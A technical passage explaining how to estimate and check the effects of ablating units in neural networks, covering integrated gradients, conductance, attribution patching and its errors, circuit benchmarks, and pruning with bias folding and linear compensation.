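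Both errors arise because the slope at the current activation differs from the slopes between there and zero. Averaging those slopes corrects this. In the saturation example, the slope is 1 for *h* between 0 and 1, and 0 for *h* between 1 and 2, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the true effect. In practice, researchers estimate the average from the slopes at a few points. At *h* = 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75, for example, the slopes are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which average 0.5.

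For one unit, this calculation always approaches the measured ablation effect as the number of points grows, because integrating a function's slope gives its total change. But it saves no computation, since zeroing the unit directly takes only one extra forward pass. Averaging slopes becomes useful when all the units move at the same time, because each backward pass then gives the slope for every unit.

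### Integrated gradients and conductance

*Integrated gradients* applies this idea to a network's inputs. The researcher chooses a baseline input, such as a black image, and changes it in small steps into the actual image. Each pixel's score is its total change multiplied by its average gradient along the way. The scores add up to the difference between the network's output on the image and on the baseline.

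Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended the method to hidden units and called the result *conductance*. As the image brightens, a unit's activation changes too, so its contribution can be added up step by step:

conductance = sum over the steps of [slope of the output in the unit's activation × change in that activation during the step]

The conductances of all the units in a layer also add up to the total change in the output. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) proved in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* that conductance equals integrated gradients computed on the hidden layer, which made conductance much easier to calculate.

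Conductance doesn't estimate the effect of zeroing one unit, because the other units in the layer change too. In the two small networks from the section on groups of units, both activations, *a* and *b*, equal 1. If they rise from 0 to 1 together, each unit gets a conductance of 0.5 in both networks. In the first network, the output is the smaller of 1 and *a* + *b*, so the slope for each unit is 1 during the first half of the rise and 0 during the second. Zeroing either unit alone has no effect. In the second, the output is *a* × *b*, and zeroing either unit lowers it by 1. The conductance scores equal the Shapley values in both networks.

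The path's starting point determines the replacement value for each unit. If the baseline is a black image, conductance compares a unit's activation with its response to that image, which needn't be zero. Unit D in the toy network outputs 3 on every input, so its activation doesn't change along the path and its conductance is 0. But its gradient times activation for the network's output is 3, which is how much zeroing the unit would lower the output.

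The baseline can also favour one answer. A tutorial for Captum, a software library for attribution methods, uses a model that predicts which advertisements people click. Its baseline is an input of all zeros, for which the model's click score is 0.2. The tutorial says that this baseline already leans towards "not clicked" and that a more neutral one would be preferable. It also warns that positive and negative values can cancel when a neuron's conductances are added over many examples.

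Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance and three other scores with the effects of ablation on 100 images, using a classifier trained on ImageNet. For each score, they took the ten highest-ranked channels per image, ablated them one at a time and recorded how far the logit of the predicted class fell. *Internal influence*, one of the scores, is the average gradient along the path, not multiplied by the change in activation.

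| Score | Pearson correlation with the measured fall |
|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 |
| Conductance | 0.79 |
| Internal influence | 0.487 |
| Activation alone | 0.07 |

Dhamdhere and colleagues think the comparison is biased towards gradient times activation, because silencing single channels is much like measuring a gradient in one large step. The correlations for each score also come from a different set of channels, so they are harder to compare.

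Conductance did better than gradient times activation at selecting channels for a new classifier. With five channels, accuracy averaged over four sets of labels was 68.9% for conductance and 56.9% for gradient times activation. With 20 channels, the figures were 87.8% and 84.4%. This test measures how much information the selected channels carry about the classes, not how much the original network depends on them.

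### Attribution patching

Language models have an especially large number of activations to test, because every neuron has a separate activation at each token. A model with 100,000 neurons produces 2 million activations on a 20-token prompt, and measuring the effect of replacing each one takes 2 million forward passes. *Attribution patching*, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all these effects with two forward passes and one backward pass:

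1. Run the model on the original prompt and store every activation, *a*.
2. Run it on an edited prompt and store every activation, *a*′.
3. Run a backward pass from the outcome to get every slope, *s*.

The score is (*a*′ − *a*) × *s*. For an attention head, whose output is a list of numbers, the researcher adds these products over the list. Estimating the effect of zeroing doesn't require the second forward pass, because the replacement value *a*′ is always 0.

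The slopes can be computed on either the original or the edited prompt, and the choice can matter a lot. In the toy network at *x* = 3, the squared error as a function of A's activation is (A − 3)², so zeroing A raises the error by 9.

| Where the researcher takes the slope | Slope | Estimated effect of zeroing A |
|---|---|---|
| Intact activation, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Halfway, 1.5 | −3 | 9 |
| Replacement value, 0 | −6 | 18 |

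The slope at the halfway point gives the exact effect here because the loss is quadratic. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) found that gradients at the midpoint gave estimates close to the true effect of swapping a model's whole hidden state. But using a separate midpoint for each unit would require one pass per unit, which attribution patching is meant to avoid.

Published methods differ in which input they use to compute gradients. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) points out that, in one benchmark, standard attribution patching takes gradients on the original input, while single-step integrated gradients takes them on the edited one. Two methods that look almost identical can therefore give different scores.

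### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, studied why attribution patching sometimes gives important units low scores. They were less concerned about unimportant units with high scores, because researchers can find those by measuring the top-scoring units directly, but would have to measure every unit to find the important ones they missed.

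Saturated attention is one reason gradients can underestimate the effect of a change. An attention head compares a *query* from the current token with a *key* from each token it can attend to, then turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose a head can attend to two tokens and the first scores 8 points higher. The first token's weight is then 0.9997, and the slope of that weight with respect to the score difference is only about 0.0003. If a query from another prompt makes the second token score 8 points higher instead, the first token's weight falls to 0.0003. A linear estimate based on the slope gives a fall of 16 × 0.0003, or about 0.005, but the actual fall is almost 1.

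Kramár and colleagues therefore recalculate the attention weights exactly with the new query or key, and use the gradient only to estimate the effect of those weights on the outcome. This *QK fix* takes less computation than two forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation between a unit's direct effect on the outcome and its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, so the total is 1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, giving −9.9, the estimated total falls to 0.1, a tenth of the true value. The counterweights that cause self-repair can produce such opposing effects.

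*GradDrop* corrects for cancellation by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and recomputing the estimate. It adds the absolute values of these estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. If the model in the example has ten layers and the indirect effect passes through only one of them, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 10. Blocking the unit's own layer gives 0, and blocking each of the other eight gives 0.1. The score is (10 + 0 + 0.8) / 9 = 1.2, much closer to the true effect of 1. GradDrop needs one backward pass per layer. Because it uses absolute values, its score doesn't show whether the unit helps or hurts.

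AtP\* combines both corrections. Kramár and colleagues tested it on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted the forward passes needed to calculate the scores and then measure units, from the highest score down, until they had found all of the *K* most important units. The QK fix greatly reduced the number of missed queries and keys, and GradDrop found the neurons that the basic method had missed most badly. On a pair of unrelated prompts, where swapping activations disrupts much more than one detail, both attribution patching and AtP\* were only somewhat less effective.

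GradDrop helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't cancel on another. For averages, they therefore recommend basic attribution patching for neurons, and attribution patching with only the QK fix for attention.

The AtP\* paper also proposes a check for units that the method still misses. A researcher replaces many random subsets of activations and compares the average effect of subsets with and without a given unit. This gives an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the effect of any unit outside the top-ranked group. The bound assumes that the effects of units roughly add up, so it can fail when other units take over the role of a replaced one.

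Kramár and colleagues tested how well the estimates ranked the units, but not how closely they matched the sizes of the measured effects. All their replacement activations came from other prompts. They expect the findings to carry over to zero and mean ablation but did not test this.

### How large the errors are

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured attribution patching's average error on the five components with the largest measured effects, and divided it by the range of the measured effects. Across 14 combinations of model and task, the resulting error was between 7% and 69%. The table shows six of these combinations. The curvature correction adds the second term of the gate expansion, and the five-step version recalculates slope and curvature at five points along the way to the replacement value.

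| Model and task | Slope only | With curvature | With curvature, five steps | Slope averaged over ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, later years | 7.4% | 0.6% | – | – |
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | – |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |

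Correcting for curvature usually reduced the error, but it more than doubled the error for Pythia-410M on names, where the replacement activations were so far from the originals that a single correction overshot. Averaging a component's slopes over enough points should reproduce its measured effect, but on facts, ten points still left errors of 41% and 64%. Either the outcome changes very sharply along the path, or the estimates and measurements differ in some other way.

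Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to the response of later layers rather than to the unit's own nonlinear function. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the unit's function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found that attribution patching was no more accurate in a version of GPT-2 small without normalisation layers, although normalisation had seemed a likely cause of the error.

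Estimates for single neurons are probably better than the table suggests, because it covers mostly attention heads. Replacing a neuron's output has a fairly linear effect on the network, while replacing the weighted sum before its nonlinear function does not. Correcting for curvature reduced the error by 56–67% for the sums but by only 2–7% for the outputs, which Zhang and Wang take as a sign that the outputs' effects were already nearly linear. The gradient with respect to a neuron's output is therefore the better choice for estimating the effect of zeroing it. With ReLU or GELU, zeroing the sum and zeroing the output have the same measured effect, but their gradient estimates can differ.

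A method can misjudge sizes and still rank components well. Zhang and Wang compared the rankings with Kendall's coefficient, another rank correlation, which is based on how many pairs of components two scores put in the same order. It ranged from 0.35 for Pythia-410M to 0.72 for Gemma-2-2B on facts, where the sizes were off by 52%. Assuming no ties, about 68% and 86% of the pairs, respectively, were in the right order.

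Attribution patching can still badly misrank individual components. In GPT-2, it ranked one head that detects repeated tokens 27th, although the head ranked 7th by measured effect, because it underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4. Including curvature in the estimate moved the head up to 12th.

To find such cases without measuring every effect, Zhang and Wang divide the size of the curvature term by the size of the first-order estimate. In Pythia-410M, they flagged the 40% of components for which this ratio was above 0.3. This identified 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. The ratio is therefore more useful for choosing which effects to remeasure than for deciding which estimates to discard.

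### Correcting estimates with a few measurements

Averaging over more prompts doesn't necessarily remove the errors. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that a component's error tends to recur from prompt to prompt, and that many components have errors of the same sign on the same prompt. In one GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the total error.

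Their method uses these patterns. On a single prompt, it measures a small sample of components exactly, finds the median error and adds it to all the unmeasured estimates. If the measured effects exceed their estimates by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the method adds 0.3 to every other estimate, so the one large error has little influence. It uses the remaining measurements on the components with the largest estimated effects.

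For neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17–26% compared with spending the same computing time only on the largest estimates. Zhang and colleagues instead learned a correction for each attention head from earlier prompts, which reduced the error in the head's estimated average effect on recalling facts by 75–79%. The initial measurements take a lot of computing, so the correction is worthwhile only for analyses that cover thousands of prompts.

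The accuracy of the basic estimate also varies between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching with real patching in two models that control robots. In GR00T N1.7, the rank correlation between the two methods was 0.972. In π0.5, attribution patching predicted that changes to directions in the instructions would have the largest positive effect of any type of change, but the measured effect was negative.

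### Do better estimates find better circuits?

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that explain language models, compared gradient estimates by the circuits they produce. Each method scored the connections between a model's components. The benchmark kept from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, highest-scoring first, replaced the rest with activations from edited prompts, and measured how closely the model's behaviour matched the original. Lower numbers in the table are better.

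| Method for scoring connections | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5-0.5B, names | Qwen-2.5-0.5B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Measured effect, edited prompts | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching, edited prompts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Attribution patching, means | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Attribution patching, fitted constants | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Integrated gradients, edited prompts | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

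In Qwen, the estimates produced much better circuits than the exact measurements they approximate. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they measured the exact effects, which take a long time to compute, on too few examples. They also note that measuring connections one at a time may not predict what happens when many are removed together. This may also help explain the success of integrated gradients, which changes all the activations together and so gives some credit to connections that have backups.

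The benchmark therefore doesn't show how accurately a gradient predicts the effect of zeroing one unit. It also favours scores based on edited prompts, because it uses the same kind of replacement to test the circuits.

A ranking close to the measured one can still produce a poor circuit. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) tested circuits for subject-verb agreement. The attribution patching circuit overlapped heavily with the one from exact patching but performed much worse, probably because it lacked one crucial connection from the input to the first MLP block.

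*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several scoring methods and filtering out components with unstable effects both worked well in a competition based on the benchmark.

### When the outcome is distance from the intact output

Gradient estimates don't work at all when the outcome is the distance between the altered output and the intact one. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) prefers one such distance, KL divergence, because optimising a task score can produce a circuit that performs the task more strongly than the original model. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another.

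But any such distance is smallest in the intact network, so if it is smooth, its slope there is zero for every unit. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) points out this problem and uses task-specific outcomes to avoid it. In the toy network at *x* = 1, zeroing A causes a squared distance of 1, but a first-order estimate would be 0 for A, B and C.

To estimate the effect of zeroing a unit, a researcher can use curvature or average the slopes along a path. In the example, the slope of the squared distance rises steadily from −2 to 0 as A's activation goes from 0 to 1, so the average slope is −1. Zeroing A changes its activation by −1, and multiplying the two gives the correct effect of 1.

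### Why zero and mean estimates can agree

The first-order estimates for zero and mean ablation can agree even when the measured effects are very different. If *μ* is the unit's mean activation, the two estimates for one input are (0 − *a*) × *s* and (*μ* − *a*) × *s*. They differ by *μ* × *s*, so after averaging over all inputs:

mean-ablation estimate − zeroing estimate = mean activation × average slope

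On the training data, the average slope of the loss is often close to zero. Suppose the unit feeds only neurons that add a trained bias to their weighted sums. Adding a small amount to the unit's activation on every input then has the same effect as adding that amount, multiplied by the unit's outgoing weight to each neuron, to that neuron's bias. If the biases are fully trained, no small change to them can lower the average loss, so the average slope for the unit is zero. The two estimates are then identical, whatever the unit's mean activation.

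In the kitchen network, A has activations of 4, 5, 5 and 6 and an outgoing weight of 2. Suppose the outputs miss their targets by −1, 0, 0 and +1. These errors average zero, as they should if the output's constant is fully trained. The slope of the squared error with respect to A is four times the error, or −4, 0, 0 and 4.

| | Signed average of estimates | Average of absolute estimates | Measured effect on the loss |
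|---|---|---|---|
| A set to zero | −2 | 10 | 100 |
| A set to its mean, 5 | −2 | 2 | 0 |

Zeroing and mean ablation have the same signed estimates, but zeroing raises the loss by 100 because it removes a constant of 10 from the output, while mean ablation leaves the loss unchanged. A signed first-order average can't detect this shift because the slope describes only small changes, and a small constant shift would do no damage in a fully trained network.

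Agreement between the two signed estimates is therefore not evidence that zeroing is harmless to later layers. The estimates can differ in models without these biases, for prompts from one narrow task, or for other outcomes, such as a logit difference. In the example, taking absolute values on each input makes the estimates differ, but still greatly underestimates the effect of zeroing. The curvature term adds 102 to the estimate for zeroing and 2 to the estimate for mean ablation, so both match the measured values.

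## What changes when units are removed for good

An experimenter puts a unit back after ablating it, whereas pruning removes it for good. But an engineer who prunes a unit can adjust the rest of the network to make up for the loss. This changes which units matter, because a unit may be easy to replace even if zeroing it does great damage.

### Folding a constant into a bias

An engineer who deletes unit A from the kitchen example can add its average contribution, 5 × 2 = 10, to the output's constant. The mean squared change in the output is then 2, as with mean ablation, instead of 102. In general:

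new bias of neuron *j* = old bias + sum over the deleted units of [mean activation × weight to neuron *j*]

This correction, called *bias folding*, adds no running time to the smaller network if the next layer already has biases.

The smaller network gives exactly the same outputs as mean ablation if the deleted units feed only weighted sums, as the hidden neurons in a transformer's MLP block do. It matches the intact network's outputs on every input only if the deleted units' total contribution to each sum never varies.

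Folding a constant channel into the next layer's bias is inexact if that layer surrounds the image with a border of zeros, as convolutional layers often do. The channel then contributes less near the edges than in the middle, and a single bias can't reproduce both. Folding is also inexact if a normalisation layer rescales the unit's output together with the outputs of other units.

Earlier researchers had trained units to output constants and then folded those constants into biases. In 2018, Evci extended this method to units whose outputs vary, called it *mean replacement*, and used it to define which units are useless. The penalty for replacing a unit is the absolute change in loss on each input, summed over the inputs. A unit is *dead* if its penalty is close to zero. This can happen because its weighted sum barely changes from input to input, because the nonlinear function turns every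 sum into the same value, or because its outgoing weights are close to zero.

A dead unit can have large incoming weights. Evci showed this by multiplying one unit's learning rate by 100 for ten steps early in the training of a small image classifier. The unit's weights grew and its mean replacement penalty fell sharply, while the network's training loss hardly changed. Pruning the units with the smallest incoming weights could therefore leave a dead unit in place.

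Evci also removed half of the 256 units in one layer of a digit classifier, choosing them by different scores. Choosing by the measured penalty generally raised the loss least, and choosing by the first-order estimate of the penalty came second. Scores based on the size of the weights did worse later in training. Evci folded in the means for every score, so the comparison doesn't show how much the folding helped.

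In a similar network with tanh, which maps any sum to a value between −1 and 1, mean replacement raised the loss by up to seven times as much. Evci suggests that a middle value may be a poor substitute for a tanh unit that is usually at one of the extremes.

### Ranking units by their variation

If a bias can replace a unit's mean, a pruning criterion should count only the unit's variation. An, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fluctuation-based Adaptive Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, applied this idea to language models in a method called FLAP. Its score for a unit is:

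score = variance of the activation × sum of the squared outgoing weights

This is the effect of mean ablation on the next layer's weighted sums, derived in the section on replacement values. FLAP standardises the scores within each layer by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, so that layers with large activations don't dominate. It then deletes the lowest-scoring units and adds their mean contributions as biases. It prunes attention layers in larger groups.

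The table shows the perplexity of LLaMA-7B on Wikipedia text, where lower is better. The intact model scores 12.62. "Wanda for units" is Wanda adapted to remove whole units instead of single weights, and LLM-Pruner is an earlier method that also removes whole structures.

| Share removed | FLAP | Wanda for units | LLM-Pruner | LLM-Pruner after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14.62 | 22.12 | 19.77 | 17.37 |
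| 50% | 31.80 | 366.43 | 112.44 | 38.12 |

FLAP did better without retraining than LLM-Pruner did after fine-tuning. An and colleagues attribute an important part of this result to the added biases, especially when they removed a large share of the model. But the methods also differ in how they score units and how many they remove from each layer, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the biases.

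Berisha, Mehnert and Condurache (2025), in *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks*, tested separately how to rank neurons and how to compensate for removing them. Their method ranks the hidden neurons of all the MLP blocks by the variance of their activations, deletes the lowest-ranked, and adds the effect of their mean activations to the next layer's biases. They removed half of these hidden neurons from DeiT-Base, an image transformer with 81.73% accuracy on ImageNet, then fine-tuned it for ten epochs (passes through the training data) to imitate the original model.

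| Method | Accuracy right after removal | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Variance ranking and folded means | 66.40% | 80.99% |
| Variance ranking only | 26.04% | 80.62% |
| Folded means only | 55.19% | 80.23% |
| SNIP, a gradient-based score | 53.24% | 80.40% |
| Weight magnitude | 0.37% | 78.88% |

Adding the removed units' mean activations to the biases raised accuracy by 40 percentage points right after removal, but by only 0.37 points after fine-tuning. This adjustment therefore matters most when the network can't be retrained. When Berisha and colleagues removed only 20% of the neurons, accuracy was still 80.87% without fine-tuning.

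They describe variance as the optimal criterion when the mean replaces the activation. This is true of the error in the activation itself, but the error in the next layer also depends on the outgoing weights. If two neurons have the same variance but outgoing weights of 1 and 10, replacing the second neuron's activation with its mean causes a squared error 100 times as large in the next layer. FLAP's score includes the outgoing weights.

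The variance also has to be calculated from the activation, not from the weighted sum before the nonlinear function. When Berisha and colleagues collected their statistics from the sums, accuracy right after removal fell from 66.40% to 0.43%. GELU, the nonlinear function in these blocks, compresses negative sums into a range from about −0.2 to 0, so a neuron's sum can vary widely while its output stays almost constant. Evci calculated means before the nonlinear function because this was easier to program, but expected means taken after it to do less damage.

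### Replacing a unit with its neighbours

A bias can't replace a unit's response to the input, but other units may be able to, as C can for A in the first toy network.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2020) turned this kind of replacement into a general method in *Neuron Merging*. If a deleted ReLU unit's weighted sum is always three times that of a remaining unit, its output is also three times as large, because ReLU(3*z*) = 3 × ReLU(*z*). The engineer can therefore multiply the deleted unit's outgoing weights by 3 and add them to the remaining unit's.

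Few units match this closely, so Kim and colleagues looked for the remaining unit whose incoming weights pointed in the most similar direction, which requires no data. With this compensation, a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 reached 93.16% accuracy with 64% fewer parameters and no fine-tuning.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *CORP*, use all the remaining units in a layer instead of a single neighbour. They run the intact network on a set of images without labels and fit a linear prediction of each deleted activation:

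predicted activation = constant + sum over the kept units of [coefficient × activation]

The method uses ridge regression, which minimises the squared prediction error plus a small penalty on large coefficients. Because the predictions are linear, they can be built into the next layer's weights and biases. The method requires no gradients or retraining.

In the kitchen network, the best linear prediction of B from A is 2 × A − 9. This gives −1, 1, 1 and 3, while B's actual values are 0, 0, 0 and 4. To replace B with this prediction, the engineer deletes B, raises A's outgoing weight from 2 to 6 and lowers the output's constant by 18. The table gives the mean squared change in the output after deleting either unit.

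| Deleted unit | No compensation | Mean folded into the bias | Predicted from the other unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 102 | 2 | 0.67 |
| B | 16 | 12 | 4 |

Zhang and Yang split the gain from compensation into two terms. For a single unit with outgoing weight *w*, and ignoring the small penalty on the coefficients, the split is:

gain = *w*² × mean² + *w*² × variance × *R*²

*R*² is the share of the unit's variance that the kept units can predict, and is 2/3 in the kitchen example. The first term is the bias correction, which makes up nearly all of the gain for an almost constant unit such as A. The second term is the variance explained by the kept units. It accounts for 8 of B's 16 points because much of B's variation can be predicted from A.

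The remaining error, *w*² × variance × (1 − *R*²), comes from variation that neither a bias nor a linear combination of the kept units can reproduce. It therefore depends on which units are kept. Removing a unit that has an exact copy leaves no error while the copy is kept, but may leave some if the copy is removed too.

Zhang and Yang rank units by mean squared activation times the size of the outgoing weights, not by this remaining error. Their score therefore includes the mean, even though a bias will replace it. In the kitchen network, this method would delete B and leave an error of 4, whereas deleting A would leave 0.67. Zhang and Yang argue that compensation may matter more than a more complex ranking.

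Their main experiments support the first half of that argument. They removed 70% of the MLP neurons and 70% of the dimensions that attention heads use to compare queries with keys in DeiT-Huge, which has 632 million parameters. Accuracy fell from 84.97% to 43.8% without compensation and to 75.4% with it. With 50% removed, the compensated model reached 83.24%. DeiT-Tiny, which has 5.7 million parameters, fell from 72.02% to 41.69% under the same conditions. Larger models seem to have more units whose activations can be predicted from the rest.

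With half of DeiT-Base's MLP neurons removed and no fine-tuning, CORP reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 66.4% for variance-based pruning. Predicting the variation probably contributed to the difference, but the methods also rank neurons differently, and only CORP removes the same share of neurons from every layer.

If the regression had overfitted, its predictions could fail on new images. Zhang and Yang checked this in DeiT-Large with half of both structures removed. On new images, compensation recovered 47% of the deleted signal's energy (its mean square) in the MLP blocks and 78% in attention. Predictions fitted to the test images themselves did only slightly better, even when the two sets of images contained different classes.

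The method corrects each block separately, so remaining errors can build up from layer to layer. It has also been tested less thoroughly on language models. Removing 30% of both structures from OPT-1.3B raised perplexity from 14.60 to 25.41, and Zhang and Yang make no claims about larger language models.

### Does the loss after removal predict accuracy after retraining?

Retraining can change every remaining weight, so it can repair damage that biases and linear predictions can't. Feng, Tao and Wang (2024) trained about 37,000 models for *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?* to test whether the loss right after pruning still predicts how good the network will be after retraining.

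In one experiment, researchers recorded the training loss right after removing each combination of units, then retrained the network and measured its accuracy on test images. Because they used the loss with the whole group removed, rather than adding up scores for single units, the measurement included interactions between the removed units.

Feng and colleagues compared the two results using Kendall's coefficient, which should be negative here because a higher loss should lead to lower accuracy. If there are no ties, a value of −0.6 means 80% of the pairs of pruned networks are in the expected order. A value of 0 means the loss predicts the order no better than chance. They considered the oracle valid only if the coefficient was below −0.2 and statistically significant.

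The experiments began with LeNet5-Mini, a digit classifier with ten filters in each convolutional layer. It is small enough to test every way of removing filters from one layer, including the 252 ways of removing five of the ten.

| Share of the layer's filters removed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.60 | −0.76 | −0.71 |
| 50% | −0.51 | −0.51 | −0.60 |
| 70% | −0.19 | −0.44 | −0.19 |
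| 80% | +0.24 | −0.44 | −0.09 |

The loss was a useful guide when they removed few filters, but it became less reliable as they removed more or pruned several layers together. With half the filters removed from two layers, the coefficients were −0.05, −0.01 and −0.26, depending on the pair of layers. With half removed from all three, the coefficient was −0.14.

In larger networks, Feng and colleagues sampled random combinations of filters to remove, taking half the filters from most layers. The last column gives the share of sampled networks that ended up more accurate than the one with the lowest loss right after removal.

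| Network and images | Kendall's coefficient | Networks that beat the lowest-loss choice |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 25.3% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 71.2% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.19 | 36.9% |

The loss right after removal barely predicted final accuracy in the first two networks. In ResNet-18, higher loss went with slightly higher final accuracy, the opposite of what the oracle assumes. The last column is weaker evidence because each percentage depends on a single selected network. If the lowest-loss network were no better than a random choice, its percentage could fall anywhere between 0 and 100.

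Feng and colleagues attribute the failure largely to the complexity of the task and the network. In LeNet5-Mini, the correlation weakened when they replaced the digits with harder images or made the network deeper or wider. Removing units gradually didn't restore the correlation. When they pruned a ResNet-50 in five rounds, retraining after each, the loss after each round's removals still didn't predict final performance.

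They also tested two pruning criteria on ResNet-50 and argue that weight magnitude behaved as expected while the Taylor criterion did not. But the correlations with final accuracy were −0.006 and 0.046, neither distinguishable from zero, so the test gives no reason to prefer either criterion.

### How far the result reaches

The experiments on large networks mostly compare badly damaged networks with each other. In the clearest example, Feng and colleagues retrained ten pruned versions of ViT-B/16, an image transformer. Right after pruning, all ten had a loss between 6.98 and 7.07, which is worse than the loss of about 6.91 (ln 1,000) from giving each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes the same probability. The small differences in loss could therefore hardly show which version would recover best. After retraining, their accuracies ranged from 74.1% to 76.3%.

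The loss may be more informative when the pruned networks differ more. In Berisha and colleagues' experiment on DeiT-Base, the methods with the highest and lowest accuracy right after removal were still the best and worst after fine-tuning, but the three in between ended in reverse order. Fine-tuning reduced the gap between best and worst from 66 percentage points to about 2. When Berisha and colleagues extended fine-tuning to 100 epochs, variance-based pruning stayed ahead of the other pruning scores, but its lead shrank.

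These experiments suggest that measuring the damage right after removal can help an engineer avoid very bad choices, but it is a poor way to choose between similar ones. Feng and colleagues propose retraining each candidate for a tenth of the usual time before comparing them. Accuracy at that point was highly correlated with accuracy after full retraining. This takes much more computation than scoring units, so it is practical only for a short list of candidates.

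Their objection doesn't apply to pruning without retraining. They note that in that setting SparseGPT, which uses the same kind of loss expansion as the older criteria, does better than pruning by weight magnitude.

### Reliance and replaceability

A large effect from zeroing a unit doesn't show that the network needs that unit to perform a task. To show that it does, a researcher would have to delete the unit, retrain the network and find that the damage remains. Even then, the result would apply only to that amount of retraining, because a longer run might repair more of the damage.

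Successful pruning doesn't show that the score used to choose units explains the original network. When Berisha and colleagues pruned DeiT-Base by weight magnitude, accuracy fell to 0.37%, so the removed neurons were collectively essential to the original network. Fine-tuning brought accuracy back to 78.88%. From that final figure alone, a reader could wrongly conclude that weight magnitude had identified neurons the original network didn't use.

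An importance score can correctly describe how much a trained network relies on a unit and still fail to predict the network's accuracy after the unit is removed and the network is retrained. Retraining changes the weights, which changes what each remaining unit does.

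## Checking a score before relying on it

An ablation effect can be large because the network relies on the unit, but also because of a coding mistake, an abnormal activation or an unlucky sample of inputs. The six checks below help tell these causes apart, starting with those that take little work and most often overturn a result.

| Check | Error it catches | Result that counts against the score |
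|---|---|---|
| 1. Repeat with a second replacement value | Damage from the zero itself | The effect nearly vanishes or changes sign |
| 2. Compare with random units of the same layer and size | Damage that any similar unit would cause | The effect is within the range for random units |
| 3. Lower the gate from 1 to 0 in steps | Damage that starts only at abnormal activations | The loss stays flat, then jumps outside the unit's normal range |
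| 4. Restore the unit while the others stay ablated | Backups, and units that need partners | A unit with no effect restores a lot, or one with a large effect restores nothing |
| 5. Compute intervals over inputs | Chance effects of the sample | The interval includes zero, or the effect fades on new inputs |
| 6. Ablate the top units for real | Errors in gradient estimates | The measured effects are much smaller than the estimates |

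### Testing the code and the outcome

None of these checks helps if the code zeroes the wrong numbers. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) reports such a mistake in existing code for GPT-2 small. Each layer of the model places the outputs of its 12 heads side by side, then multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them. The code zeroed the positions that had held one head's output, but did so after the mixing, which removed a little of every head's output. The resulting scores had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two top-five lists shared no heads. A short test can catch this by confirming that only the chosen head's numbers change before the mixing, and that the original output returns when the ablation is switched off.

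The score also has to be sensitive enough to show an ablation's effect. GPT-2 small got 0% of Huang's arithmetic problems right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. On a word-copying task it got 99.5% right, so an ablation with a small effect might not change its accuracy. Huang therefore used the log-probability of the correct answer.

### A second replacement value

After zeroing, the obvious second test is mean ablation, which replaces the unit's output with its average. If that average is close to zero, the two ablations are almost the same, so their agreement is very little evidence that the score is reliable. Resample ablation is then a better second test.

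A forum report from 2026 describes a score that failed this check. Its author wanted to explain *induction*, in which a model given "A B … A" predicts B, and trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 12 of the language model Gemma-2-2B. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that splits a layer's activations into features. One feature responded strongly to 2,000 artificial induction sequences, and the author ablated the layer's attention heads one at a time to find out which ones caused this response.

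| Head | Change in the feature after zeroing | Change after mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

After the zeroing experiment, the author had half-drafted a write-up of a circuit in which head 3 drives the feature. The confidence intervals for heads 3 and 6 didn't overlap, so testing more sequences wouldn't have exposed the problem. Mean ablation showed that the circuit was unsupported, because none of these heads lowered the feature when ablated this way.

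This doesn't prove that head 3 is irrelevant. Its constant output may help keep the feature active, or several heads may carry the signal, so that the others compensate when one is ablated. The author acknowledges that such backup heads may exist but didn't test for them. Another feature in the same study passed the check. Its activation fell by about 30% with either method when the author ablated head 6.

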